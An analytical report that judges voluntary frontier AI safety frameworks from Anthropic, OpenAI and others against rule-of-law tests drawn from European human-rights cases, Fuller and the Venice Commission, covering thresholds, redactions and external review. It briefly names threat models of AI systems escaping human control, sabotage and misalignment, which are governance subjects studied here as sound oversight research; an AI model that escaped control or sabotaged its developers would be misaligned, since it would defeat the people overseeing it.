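# Voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks judged by rule-of-law standards

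## Safety frameworks and the legal tests used to judge them

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI company says how it will test its most advanced, or "frontier", models for dangerous abilities, and what it will do if it finds them. The dangers are severe, such as help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control. Companies write these policies themselves and can change them, and no law required them when the first ones appeared. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

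Courts and legal philosophers have long had tests for whether a rule functions as one. They ask whether the people it affects can find and read it, and whether those people can predict, at least roughly, how the decision-maker will apply it. They also ask how much discretion the rule leaves the decision-maker and whether someone independent can review the decision. Lawyers developed these tests for governments, and whether they should apply to a private company's policies, such as an AI safety framework, is disputed.

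### What a framework contains

The fullest comparison of the frameworks is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR describes the frameworks as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying frontier models at an acceptable level. In an earlier edition, from March 2025, METR wrote that there was no consensus on what level is acceptable.

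Most frameworks work similarly. The company starts from a threat model, a plausible route from something a model can do to a catastrophe. It then sets a capability threshold on that route, the level of ability at which ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough. It runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, and tries to draw out the model's full ability so that the tests don't underestimate it. If the model reaches the threshold, the company applies stronger safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Others limit what users can get from the model once it is released. If the safeguards are not ready, many frameworks call for the company to halt deployment, and some call for it to halt development too. A committee or a senior officer makes the decision.

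Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework of the same year had two levels. A model at the "High" level needed sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needed them during development. OpenAI derived its thresholds from threat models that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed and approved.

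*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of a sound framework as an "if-then" relationship in which, if a measurable sign of risk reaches a certain point, a measurable level of control must be in place. Legal rules also attach a consequence to a condition, which is one reason people think of applying legal tests to these frameworks.

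Some frameworks lack one or more parts. In both 2025 editions of its survey, METR looked for nine elements in the policies of twelve companies and counted those it found.

| Element | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
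| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out full capability | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability arrangements | 10 | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

The counts show whether a policy has a passage on a subject, but not how firm that passage is. By this count, the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds in December 2025, so a quarter of the documents lacked the conditions on which the rest of the framework depends. All twelve companies had included provisions for changing their frameworks.

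### Origins, and what the Seoul commitments added

METR proposed frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By then, only a handful of companies had published frameworks, all voluntarily.

Companies made the practice a shared public promise at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted in May 2024. The British government published the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May and added more signatories in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. The first sixteen included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

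*Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, sets out the companies' main commitments. Each company would describe the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" if nothing reduced it, and how it would stay below them. It would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. It would publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and be open about how it was carrying out the commitments.

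The weak point of the commitments is that each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, so two signatories can keep the same promise while accepting very different risks. The commitments were also voluntary, and no signatory accepted any body's authority to judge whether it had kept them.

Twenty companies had made the promise by early 2025. In December of that year, METR counted published frameworks from the same twelve companies as in March: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, which METR mentioned but did not count. California's statute SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now both call for such documents from developers of the most capable models.

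The frameworks vary a good deal in quality. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. They concluded that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict a company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its word, a criticism that lawyers would recognise.

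### Accessibility and foreseeability

The leading statement of what makes a rule accessible and foreseeable comes from a case that *The Sunday Times* brought to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. In 1972 the newspaper planned to publish an article on thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects, while the affected families were negotiating with Distillers, the company that had sold it in Britain. The English courts stopped publication as a contempt of court. Under the Convention, a state may restrict free expression only if the restriction is "prescribed by law", and the newspaper argued that the English rules on contempt were too uncertain to qualify.

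In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights drew two requirements from the phrase "prescribed by law", and it has repeated them ever since. The law must be adequately accessible, meaning that citizens can get an indication, adequate in the circumstances, of the rules that apply to a given case. It must also be precise enough for them to foresee, with advice if need be, the consequences of an action to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances. The Court did not require certainty, because certainty can bring excessive rigidity and the law has to keep pace with events. It accepted that many laws are therefore vague to some extent and get their meaning from practice.

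The result shows how forgiving the standard can be. The English judges had relied on two different principles. One was that nobody may bring public pressure to bear on a party in order to influence a settlement, and this was well established. The other was that nobody may publish material that prejudges the issues in a pending case. The newspaper called this principle new, and the European Court admitted to some doubts about its precision. It still held that the editor could have foreseen the risk. His own lawyers had told him that the article differed from earlier ones because it dealt with evidence of liability. (The newspaper won all the same, on the separate ground that the ban was not necessary in a democratic society.)

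For a safety framework, accessibility means that an outsider can find the text that governs a decision, in the version in force at the time. Foreseeability means that a reader with that text, and perhaps an expert adviser, could say roughly what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. Technical language does not in itself fail this test, since the Court allows for advice, and neither does leaving room for honest judgment. A framework fails when a competent adviser who has read all of it could not predict even roughly what the company would do.

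### Limits on discretion

The police suspected James Malone, an antique dealer, of receiving stolen goods and tapped his telephone under a warrant from the Home Secretary. Nobody disputed that English law allowed the tap, but in *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984) the European Court of Human Rights rejected the British government's argument that this settled the matter. The Court held that the Convention's phrase "in accordance with the law" also concerns the quality of the law, which must give people some protection against arbitrary use of power. Lawyers have called this the quality-of-law test.

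The government also argued that foreseeability matters only for rules that people have to obey. The rules on telephone tapping were addressed to officials and required nothing of Malone, so it was enough that officials followed them. The Court accepted that a suspect has no right to know when the police will listen in so that he can watch his words. But it held that citizens must have an adequate indication of the circumstances and conditions in which the authorities may use such a power. Because the public cannot observe how officials use a secret power, the Court held that unfettered discretion would be contrary to the rule of law. The law must show how far the discretion reaches and how officials are to exercise it.

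Britain lost *Malone* even though a good deal was public, including an official report on interception, a government White Paper, ministers' statements in Parliament, and statistics showing a fairly low number of warrants. The Court was troubled that nobody could say with reasonable certainty which parts of these arrangements were legal rules and which parts ministers could change when they liked. The government had twice widened what counted as "serious crime", a condition for a warrant, without going back to Parliament. Later judges have sometimes given published policy more weight, but the distinction that decided *Malone*, between describing how someone currently uses a power and limiting that power, remains useful.

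In *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered a police search power that had a clear basis in statute but was too broad. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, a senior police officer could authorise searches throughout an area if he considered it "expedient" for preventing terrorism. Any constable in uniform could then stop and search anyone there on a hunch, with no grounds for suspicion. The two applicants, a demonstrator and a journalist, were stopped on their way to a protest at a London arms fair. The Court observed that "expedient" means no more than "advantageous" or "helpful", so the senior officer never had to consider whether the power was necessary or proportionate.

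The worry proved justified. Each authorisation lasted 28 days, but the police in London kept renewing them for the whole city. Searches under the power rose from about 37,000 in 2006/07 to more than 117,000 the following year. Lord Carlile, the independent reviewer of the Act, reported in 2009 that none of the searches had ever led to a conviction for a terrorism offence.

Two details of the judgment apply well to safety frameworks. The police code of practice governed how an officer should carry out a search but did not restrict the decision to search. A safety framework can likewise prescribe tests, reports and meetings in great detail and still place no limit on the decision to release a model. The government also pointed out that anyone could challenge a search before a judge. The Court replied that without a duty on the officer to show reasonable suspicion, it would be difficult if not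 impossible to prove that he had misused the power. Review of a safety framework has the same problem if the developer's discretion is so broad that the reviewer has no standard to apply.

The discretion test therefore covers the power to interpret, waive, or rewrite a threshold, as well as the power to choose among outcomes at that threshold, because a decision-maker can use any of these powers to reach the same result.

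### External review

Review means that someone independent of the decision-maker examines the decision. In *Al-Nashif v Bulgaria* (2002), Bulgaria had deported a man on national security grounds, and the national court refused to hear his appeal because of those grounds. The European Court found a violation and held that, even in matters of national security, a measure that affects fundamental rights requires some form of adversarial proceedings before an independent body competent to review the reasons and the relevant evidence. The Court allowed limits on the use of classified information and did not require the body to be an ordinary court.

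A company can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, an outside evaluator may be independent but see only the evidence the company provides, while a board committee may see everything but have members who depend on the company for their seats. Confidentiality is the usual reason for keeping outsiders away from evidence about weapons risks, but it did not fully exempt Bulgaria from review.

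The timing of review also matters. The Venice Commission's *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), a guide by the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, cites *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) on this point. Although Britain's system for intercepting communications in bulk had independent and effective oversight and a robust judicial remedy, the European Court of Human Rights found it deficient, in part because nobody independent had to authorise an interception before it began. Review afterwards may come too late for decisions that are hard to undo, such as releasing a model's weights, since a company cannot recall the copies.

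In *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026), an association complained to the European Court of Human Rights about Bulgaria's rules on covert agents. The Court treated the mere existence of the rules as an interference with the association's rights, examined the legal framework in the abstract, and found that it lacked minimum safeguards against arbitrariness and abuse. Strasbourg Observers (2026), a blog about the Court's case law, identifies effective safeguards, especially review and supervision, as the key requirement in this line of cases. A court can thus judge the quality of a set of rules from the text, before anyone proves a particular misuse. Much of what an outsider can do with a company's safety framework is likewise to assess its text.

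### Other statements of the same standards

The European case law is one version of an older idea. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the best-known list in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He told the story of a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, and from the failures he drew eight requirements:

1. There are general rules, and not just orders for each case.
2. The lawmaker publishes them.
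3. They apply to the future and not to the past.
4. People can understand them.
5. They do not contradict one another.
6. They do not demand the impossible.
7. They stay reasonably constant over time.
8. Officials act in keeping with the rules as announced.

Fuller's publication requirement is the same as accessibility. Generality, clarity, consistency, constancy and prospective application all help people foresee decisions. His requirement that official action match the announced rules bears on discretion. He had no separate principle for independent review, and this is where the European cases add most. Fuller treated the eight principles as matters of degree. A total failure in any one means there is no legal system, but short of that a system can do better or worse, and none satisfies all eight perfectly. This approach suits safety frameworks because they are still new.

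The Venice Commission turned the rule of law into questions for assessing a country's legal system. It adopted its first Rule of Law Checklist in 2016 and replaced it in December 2025. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission adopts its Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) gives technological change, backsliding on the rule of law and the growing influence of the private sector as reasons for the update. The Commission's questions on accessibility include whether a consolidated version of the law with all amendments is publicly available, and whether amendments are published a reasonable time before they take effect. The Commission also holds that executive power must not be unfettered, that the law must indicate the scope of any discretion, and that discretion must be subject to judicial or other independent review. Decision-makers should in principle give reasons. The Commission warns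 against treating stability as an end in itself, since law must be able to adapt.

American constitutional law reaches similar results through the doctrine of fair notice, also known as the vagueness doctrine. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court reviewed a demonstrator's conviction under a city ordinance against noise that disturbed schools. The Court's objections to vague laws closely resemble the European ones. Vague laws trap people who had no reasonable opportunity to know what was forbidden, and they let police, judges and juries decide case by case what the law means. The Court upheld the ordinance because people could tell from the context of a school day what kind of noise it prohibited.

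The vagueness doctrine is less strict for economic regulation. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop that sold pipes and similar goods challenged a village law requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Supreme Court upheld the law. It reasoned that economic regulation often covers a narrow subject, and that businesses can be expected to look up the law before they act and may be able to ask the regulator what a term means. The Court also tolerated more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal ones, and less where a law threatens constitutional rights such as free speech.

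A legislature that regulates AI companies can rely on this looser standard because few businesses are better equipped to consult lawyers and question officials. But when a company writes its own framework, the well-advised business is the author, and the readers who need clarity are outsiders. Most of them cannot ask the company for a ruling on what a threshold means, so the Court's reasons for leniency do not apply to them.

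### Who needs to foresee what

In the classic cases, the person who must be able to foresee how a rule will apply is usually the person it can hurt, such as an editor who wants to know whether a judge will ban his article. A safety framework does not expose outsiders to punishment, and its readers want different things from it.

Employees are most like the citizen in the case law. An engineer preparing a launch needs to know which tests must come first, who may waive them, and whom to tell if a colleague skips one. *Sunday Times* requires a law to be clear enough for people to regulate their conduct by it, and staff cannot do that if a framework's wording is vague. Business customers who build products on a model have a narrower interest in knowing on what grounds the company might restrict or withdraw it.

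Companies read each other's frameworks to guess whether a competitor will stop at a threshold, since a company may be more willing to stop if it expects others to do the same. These guesses can also influence the companies' own policies. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

Regulators care more about verification than prediction. California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. An inspector needs statements that can turn out true or false, such as "we will complete these tests before release." A promise to "take appropriate steps" hardly meets that requirement.

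Foresight does not help the people exposed to the risk protect themselves, because nobody can avoid a pandemic by learning that a company is about to release a certain model. They resemble the telephone subscriber in *Malone*, who could not adapt his behaviour to a tap he did not know about but was still entitled to know the conditions for tapping. Foreseeability does help them judge whether someone has used power arbitrarily, which the Venice Commission lists among the functions of legal certainty. If the text is clear, members of the public can object before a decision, press their representatives for a law, or compare the company's conduct with its promise afterwards. To do so, they need to know the conditions and the decision-maker, but not the details of a weapons-related test, which might themselves be dangerous.

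### Whether the tests apply to a private company

The simplest objection to judging these frameworks by rule-of-law standards is that a company that binds itself coerces nobody. A state can imprison, deport and search people, while a company that publishes a safety framework only restricts its own freedom to do what the law allows. Room for judgment is normal for a business owner, even though it is a defect in a police officer's power to search.

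The doctrines also, by their own terms, restrain only states. Article 8 of the European Convention, on which Malone relied, concerns interference "by a public authority", and the quality-of-law test applies only after such an interference with a protected right. Nobody could therefore bring a case against Anthropic or OpenAI at the European Court of Human Rights over a vague threshold. The American doctrine of fair notice derives from constitutional guarantees of due process, which bind governments.

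Another objection is that legal tests may not suit the purpose of these documents. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may be better understood as tools for improving a company's own risk management than as instruments of external accountability. They accept that discretionary language may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain. If a framework is a working document, judging it like a statute applies the wrong standard and may lead companies to promise less, because precise commitments are easier to criticize.

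These objections have force, and the legal one is right about legal claims. The argument from coercion is weaker. The British government made a similar argument in *Malone*, when it said that the rules on telephone tapping bound only officials and imposed nothing on the citizen. That did not settle the matter, because the citizen bore the consequences of the officials' decisions. A safety framework is likewise addressed to the people who hold the power, while a bad decision would harm people outside the company. Those people have not agreed to the risk. Most of them have no contract with the company and no vote in it, and compensation would mean little if a model helped someone start an epidemic. The analogy does not establish a legal right, since the decision belongs to a company and not to a ministry, but it shows why "we bind only ourselves" does not end the discussion.

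Legal writers were applying ideas about law to private institutions before safety frameworks existed. Fuller defined law broadly, as the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules, and his definition included the rules of clubs, churches and universities. Nicolas Suzor, an Australian legal scholar, applied rule-of-law values to internet platforms in his article *Digital Constitutionalism* (2018). He examined the terms of service of fourteen major platforms to see whether their governance of users was consensual, transparent, equally applied, reasonably stable and fairly enforced, and found that they did poorly. He argued that contract law contains few of these values because it treats the terms as a bargain between equals, when in practice one side writes rules for millions.

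Suzor's argument about platforms applies only partly to safety frameworks. Platforms govern their users by deleting posts and closing accounts, whereas a safety framework governs the company that adopts it. His method still applies, since it uses the values of public law to criticise private power without claiming that public law already applies to that power.

In 2016 the Venice Commission was concerned mainly with private bodies that carry out public tasks. In its updated Checklist, the Commission maintains that abuse of power must be prevented "wherever the power resides, whether with public or private actors". It extends its questions to companies so dominant in a sector that their decisions can affect ordinary citizens much as those of public authorities do. For private providers of AI, it asks whether a governance framework requires risk and impact assessments and whether an independent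 mechanism ensures oversight. Verfassungsblog's *Keeping Up with Changing Times* (2026) likewise describes the update as a response to private actors who govern formally private spaces.

The Checklist is soft law, meaning non-binding norms, and the Venice Commission offers it as a tool for assessing countries. It mainly calls for legislatures to regulate powerful companies and for courts to supervise them. It does not require a company's voluntary policy to read like a statute. If anything, the text counts against relying on voluntary policies, because the Commission does not want the power of such companies left "purely to control through 'freedom of contract' or market forces".

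It is fair to judge the frameworks by rule-of-law standards mainly because of how others use them. Two governments announced the Seoul commitments as a step towards safe AI, and Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as mechanisms of external accountability. The companies publish them to an audience that includes legislators. A private working document would not need to be clear to the public, but companies offer these frameworks, and governments accept them, as a reason to trust a company with a dangerous decision, which gives the frameworks part of the role of law.

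For companies, the four tests measure the quality of a framework, and failing one does not breach human rights law. Treating the tests this way also makes it easier to answer the worry that they penalise candour, because a company that publishes nothing fails the accessibility test outright. The tests should be stricter when the stakes are higher, as they are in the courts, so an irreversible decision needs tighter wording and earlier review than a routine update. When governments restrict or withhold models, the same tests can apply as law where the Convention or a national constitution covers the government's action.

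A framework that passes these tests may still be unsafe. In a 1977 essay, the philosopher Joseph Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife good at cutting whatever its owner means to cut. A company could publish a clear threshold, follow it faithfully and submit to an independent check, yet have set the threshold far too high.

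## Accessibility: can outsiders find the text that governs a decision?

Accessibility is the easiest of the four tests for a company to meet, because posting a document on a website costs almost nothing. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed a dated framework for each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The Institute also looked at three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but could find no public safety framework for any of them, according to a companion table, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Z.ai, under its earlier name Zhipu, had promised at Seoul to publish one.

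A company can publish a framework and still make decisions partly under other documents. OpenAI and Anthropic now have two frameworks each, and both keep further rules and evidence private.

### Versions and changes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in its ninth version, numbered 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The company keeps a public page with links to earlier versions and dated notes on what changed. For several versions it also provides a redline showing each edit. An archive like this is necessary because five of the nine versions took effect between February and July 2026, and anyone judging a decision made in March needs the text that was in force then. In 2024 Anthropic also used the page to list ways it had fallen short of its own policy, including finishing a round of evaluations three days late.

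The page has no redline for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026, which dropped Anthropic's promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. A reader who wants to know exactly which commitments disappeared has to compare two long documents by hand. Anthropic did publish its reasons separately, and a redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable.

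Neither company promises the advance notice of amendments that the Venice Commission looks for in a legal system. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version of its policy on or before the date it takes effect, so it may give no advance notice. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the newer of its two documents, OpenAI commits to publishing material changes, with its justification for them, within 30 days of the update. OpenAI could therefore decide on a release under a revised rule up to a month before outsiders learn what changed.

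### Two frameworks at each company

California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety frameworks, but each chose to write a second document for regulators and keep the first as a voluntary policy.

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 as its legally required framework in California. In Europe, the document is only the public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework, which OpenAI wrote under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI also still uses its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for how the company manages the most serious risks, and described the new document as applying the relevant parts of the older one to specific legal duties.

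Anthropic made the same split in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic described this in its announcement as the document that serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or otherwise differ from it. At first, readers could view the compliance framework in an online portal but could not easily download or copy it. Its coverage may also have changed, because the December announcement did not mention harmful manipulation among the risks, but Anthropic's July 2026 summary of its commitments does.

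| Document | Status | Harm it is concerned with | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025 edition) | Voluntary | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Legal | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
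| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Legal | Harms as the statutes define them | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |

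Suppose a reader wants to predict whether OpenAI would release a model that lets a small group automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework places this ability in the second of three tiers for cyber risk. It says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough safeguards. For more on who makes the decision, the reader has to turn to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI cites for detail on how it governs deployment. The Preparedness Framework uses "High" and "Critical" levels instead of numbered tiers, and the new framework has no table to convert between them, so the reader has to work out how they correspond.

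At Anthropic, a reader might start with the wrong document. The voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a reader who knew only that policy could not tell how Anthropic would treat a model that excels at hacking. The compliance framework covers that subject. But it is the voluntary policy that names the people who decide whether to go ahead, normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. It also sets out when Anthropic would delay development because of what its competitors are doing.

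OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, but its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has no clause on which one prevails if they conflict. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no such clause either. Readers can't simply treat the legal document as the minimum and the voluntary one as an addition, because the voluntary policy isn't stricter throughout. A model that could help someone kill two hundred people meets the definition in OpenAI's legal document but not the one in its voluntary policy, the 2025 Preparedness Framework. The voluntary policy is stricter on halting training. It required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, whereas the legal document covers only released models and some that OpenAI uses internally.

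The penalties also apply only to the framework that California's statute requires. The law firm Steptoe lists failure to publish or update that framework among the possible violations, but a company that neglected to update its voluntary policy would not break that rule.

Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate so that its voluntary policy can stay focused on the measures it considers most important, rather than expand to address every legal obligation. This is reasonable, since a single document written for several legislatures would probably be longer and harder to follow. The companies could keep both documents and still spare readers most of the trouble by publishing a short guide that matches the two sets of thresholds and shows which text controls a release.

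### Redactions

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains particular decisions to go ahead. What it removes from these reports therefore matters as much to an outsider as what it leaves out of the policy.

The Responsible Scaling Policy gives a non-exhaustive list of four grounds for redaction: legal duties such as export controls and contracts, intellectual property, public safety, and personal privacy. Intellectual property is the broadest, because it covers any "confidential business information". Anthropic says it will aim to minimize redactions. Since July 2026 the policy has also required Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim to give a brief reason, though the policy warns that the reason will often be very general.

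Anthropic applied a stricter test for commercial secrets in its earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. The company said it had removed such material where no comparable public benefit justified revealing it. The current list of grounds for redaction does not include this weighing, but outside reviewers must still consider whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's.

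The policy calls a report "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for evaluating the overall risk, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. Such redaction requires Anthropic to obtain an external review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

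This is a good definition because it depends on what the reader can no longer judge, rather than on how much text is redacted. But outsiders cannot apply it, since they would have to know what is missing. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company, can find that the definition is met. Anthropic adds that many employees will see the unredacted report and can object. It narrowed this check in July 2026. It had promised to show the full text to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show it to at least 200 people.

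*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up that its research gained from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two overall. This matters because a doubling in the rate of AI progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models covered posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Readers of the public version had little reason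 to suspect that the judgment was so close.

Anthropic redacted more when METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Other reviews have been redacted much less. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the Risk Report of February 2026, mentions five passages missing from the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic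 did not use its right to redact their review.

A duty to disclose redactions does not cover what a company never wrote down. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with revealing a good deal in its August report that it did not have to, provided that it has not silently left out the worst. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the same report disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with Anthropic's models over eleven months while the filters against bioweapons misuse were off. This is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, since a company that used redaction mainly to avoid embarrassment would probably have cut it.

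### What the companies keep internal

OpenAI's plan for responding to AI safety incidents is an internal document. The public learns from the Frontier Governance Framework that the plan exists, that it contains procedures for judging how severe an incident is, and that OpenAI will check whether the law requires a report. The framework does not include the severity levels. OpenAI also writes that it sets in advance the test scores that may indicate a model has reached a new tier, but the framework does not give those scores. OpenAI does not commit to publishing the written justification it prepares when it accepts a risk.

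The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but it has not described such a tier.

Anthropic's evaluation cut-offs are missing for another reason. The company says in its policy that it cannot yet give very specific detail about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. An outsider may therefore be looking for a rule that nobody has written, in which case more disclosure would not help.

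Outsiders can see more after a release. OpenAI publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. California's statute requires developers to publish the results of assessments under their frameworks and disclose the involvement of any outside evaluators. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, under which comparable disclosures go directly to regulators, so the European public may not be able to read them.

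In late 2025, it was hard to find out who made the decisions at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute reported that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named several councils that might approve a response plan, joined by "and/or". Meta assigned release decisions to a leadership team without making clear who belonged to it, and xAI's framework identified no oversight body. These gaps are harder to excuse than missing test details, because knowing which committee approves a launch doesn't help an attacker. There is a little evidence about redactions at two of the three companies. Google and Meta took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the companies, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had withheld further information important to its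 conclusions.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some material private. A full account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, and a detailed test for weapons knowledge could teach that knowledge. Anthropic redacts its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its goals for better safeguards, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Companies also have trade secrets, and the commercial reason for protecting them overlaps with a safety reason. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, and people who worry about an AI race would also want to avoid speeding them up.

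Published summaries answer the security concern fairly well. In 2024 Anthropic described its planned protections for model weights in general terms, such as requiring several people to authorise access and planting fake weights to bait intruders. A reader could see what kind of protection to expect without learning how to defeat it. The same approach would work for incident plans, since a company could publish its severity levels and deadlines but keep the technical response private, and for many test cut-offs, since a pass mark reveals much less than the questions do. Such summaries would be enough under *Malone*, which required notice of the conditions for using a power but not of each use.

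Summaries are a weaker answer when the secret evidence determines whether the company has crossed a threshold. If the dispute is about the pace of research, the figures needed to settle it are themselves the trade secret. Even then, a company can report its uncertainty accurately. Anthropic could have told the public in August that its estimate was close to two and might exceed it, and it is hard to see what technical secret this would have revealed.

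The realistic alternative to publishing the underlying figures is to show them to someone the public has reason to trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions in METR's assessment but accepts them as a condition of having the assessment at all. He wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

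## Foreseeability: can a reader predict what a company will do at a threshold?

An outsider reading the governing text needs to be able to predict whether the company will conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, which safeguards it will then apply, and whether it will hold the model back if those safeguards are not ready. A framework can be clear on one of these points and vague on the others. For example, an exact threshold is of little use if the company may respond to it however it likes.

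### A model that hacks without human help

Suppose a company has trained a model that finds unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems and writes working attacks on them without human help. Security specialists call these flaws zero-days because the software's makers have had no time to fix them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if the model can develop working zero-day attacks "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI uses the same description for the highest tier of cyber risk in its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Experts could disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened", but they would recognise a clear case.

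OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by combining its unpublished test cut-offs with other evidence, such as experts' attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, and making a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This helps a reader a good deal, but it describes past practice and is not a promise, a difference that counted against the British government in *Malone*.

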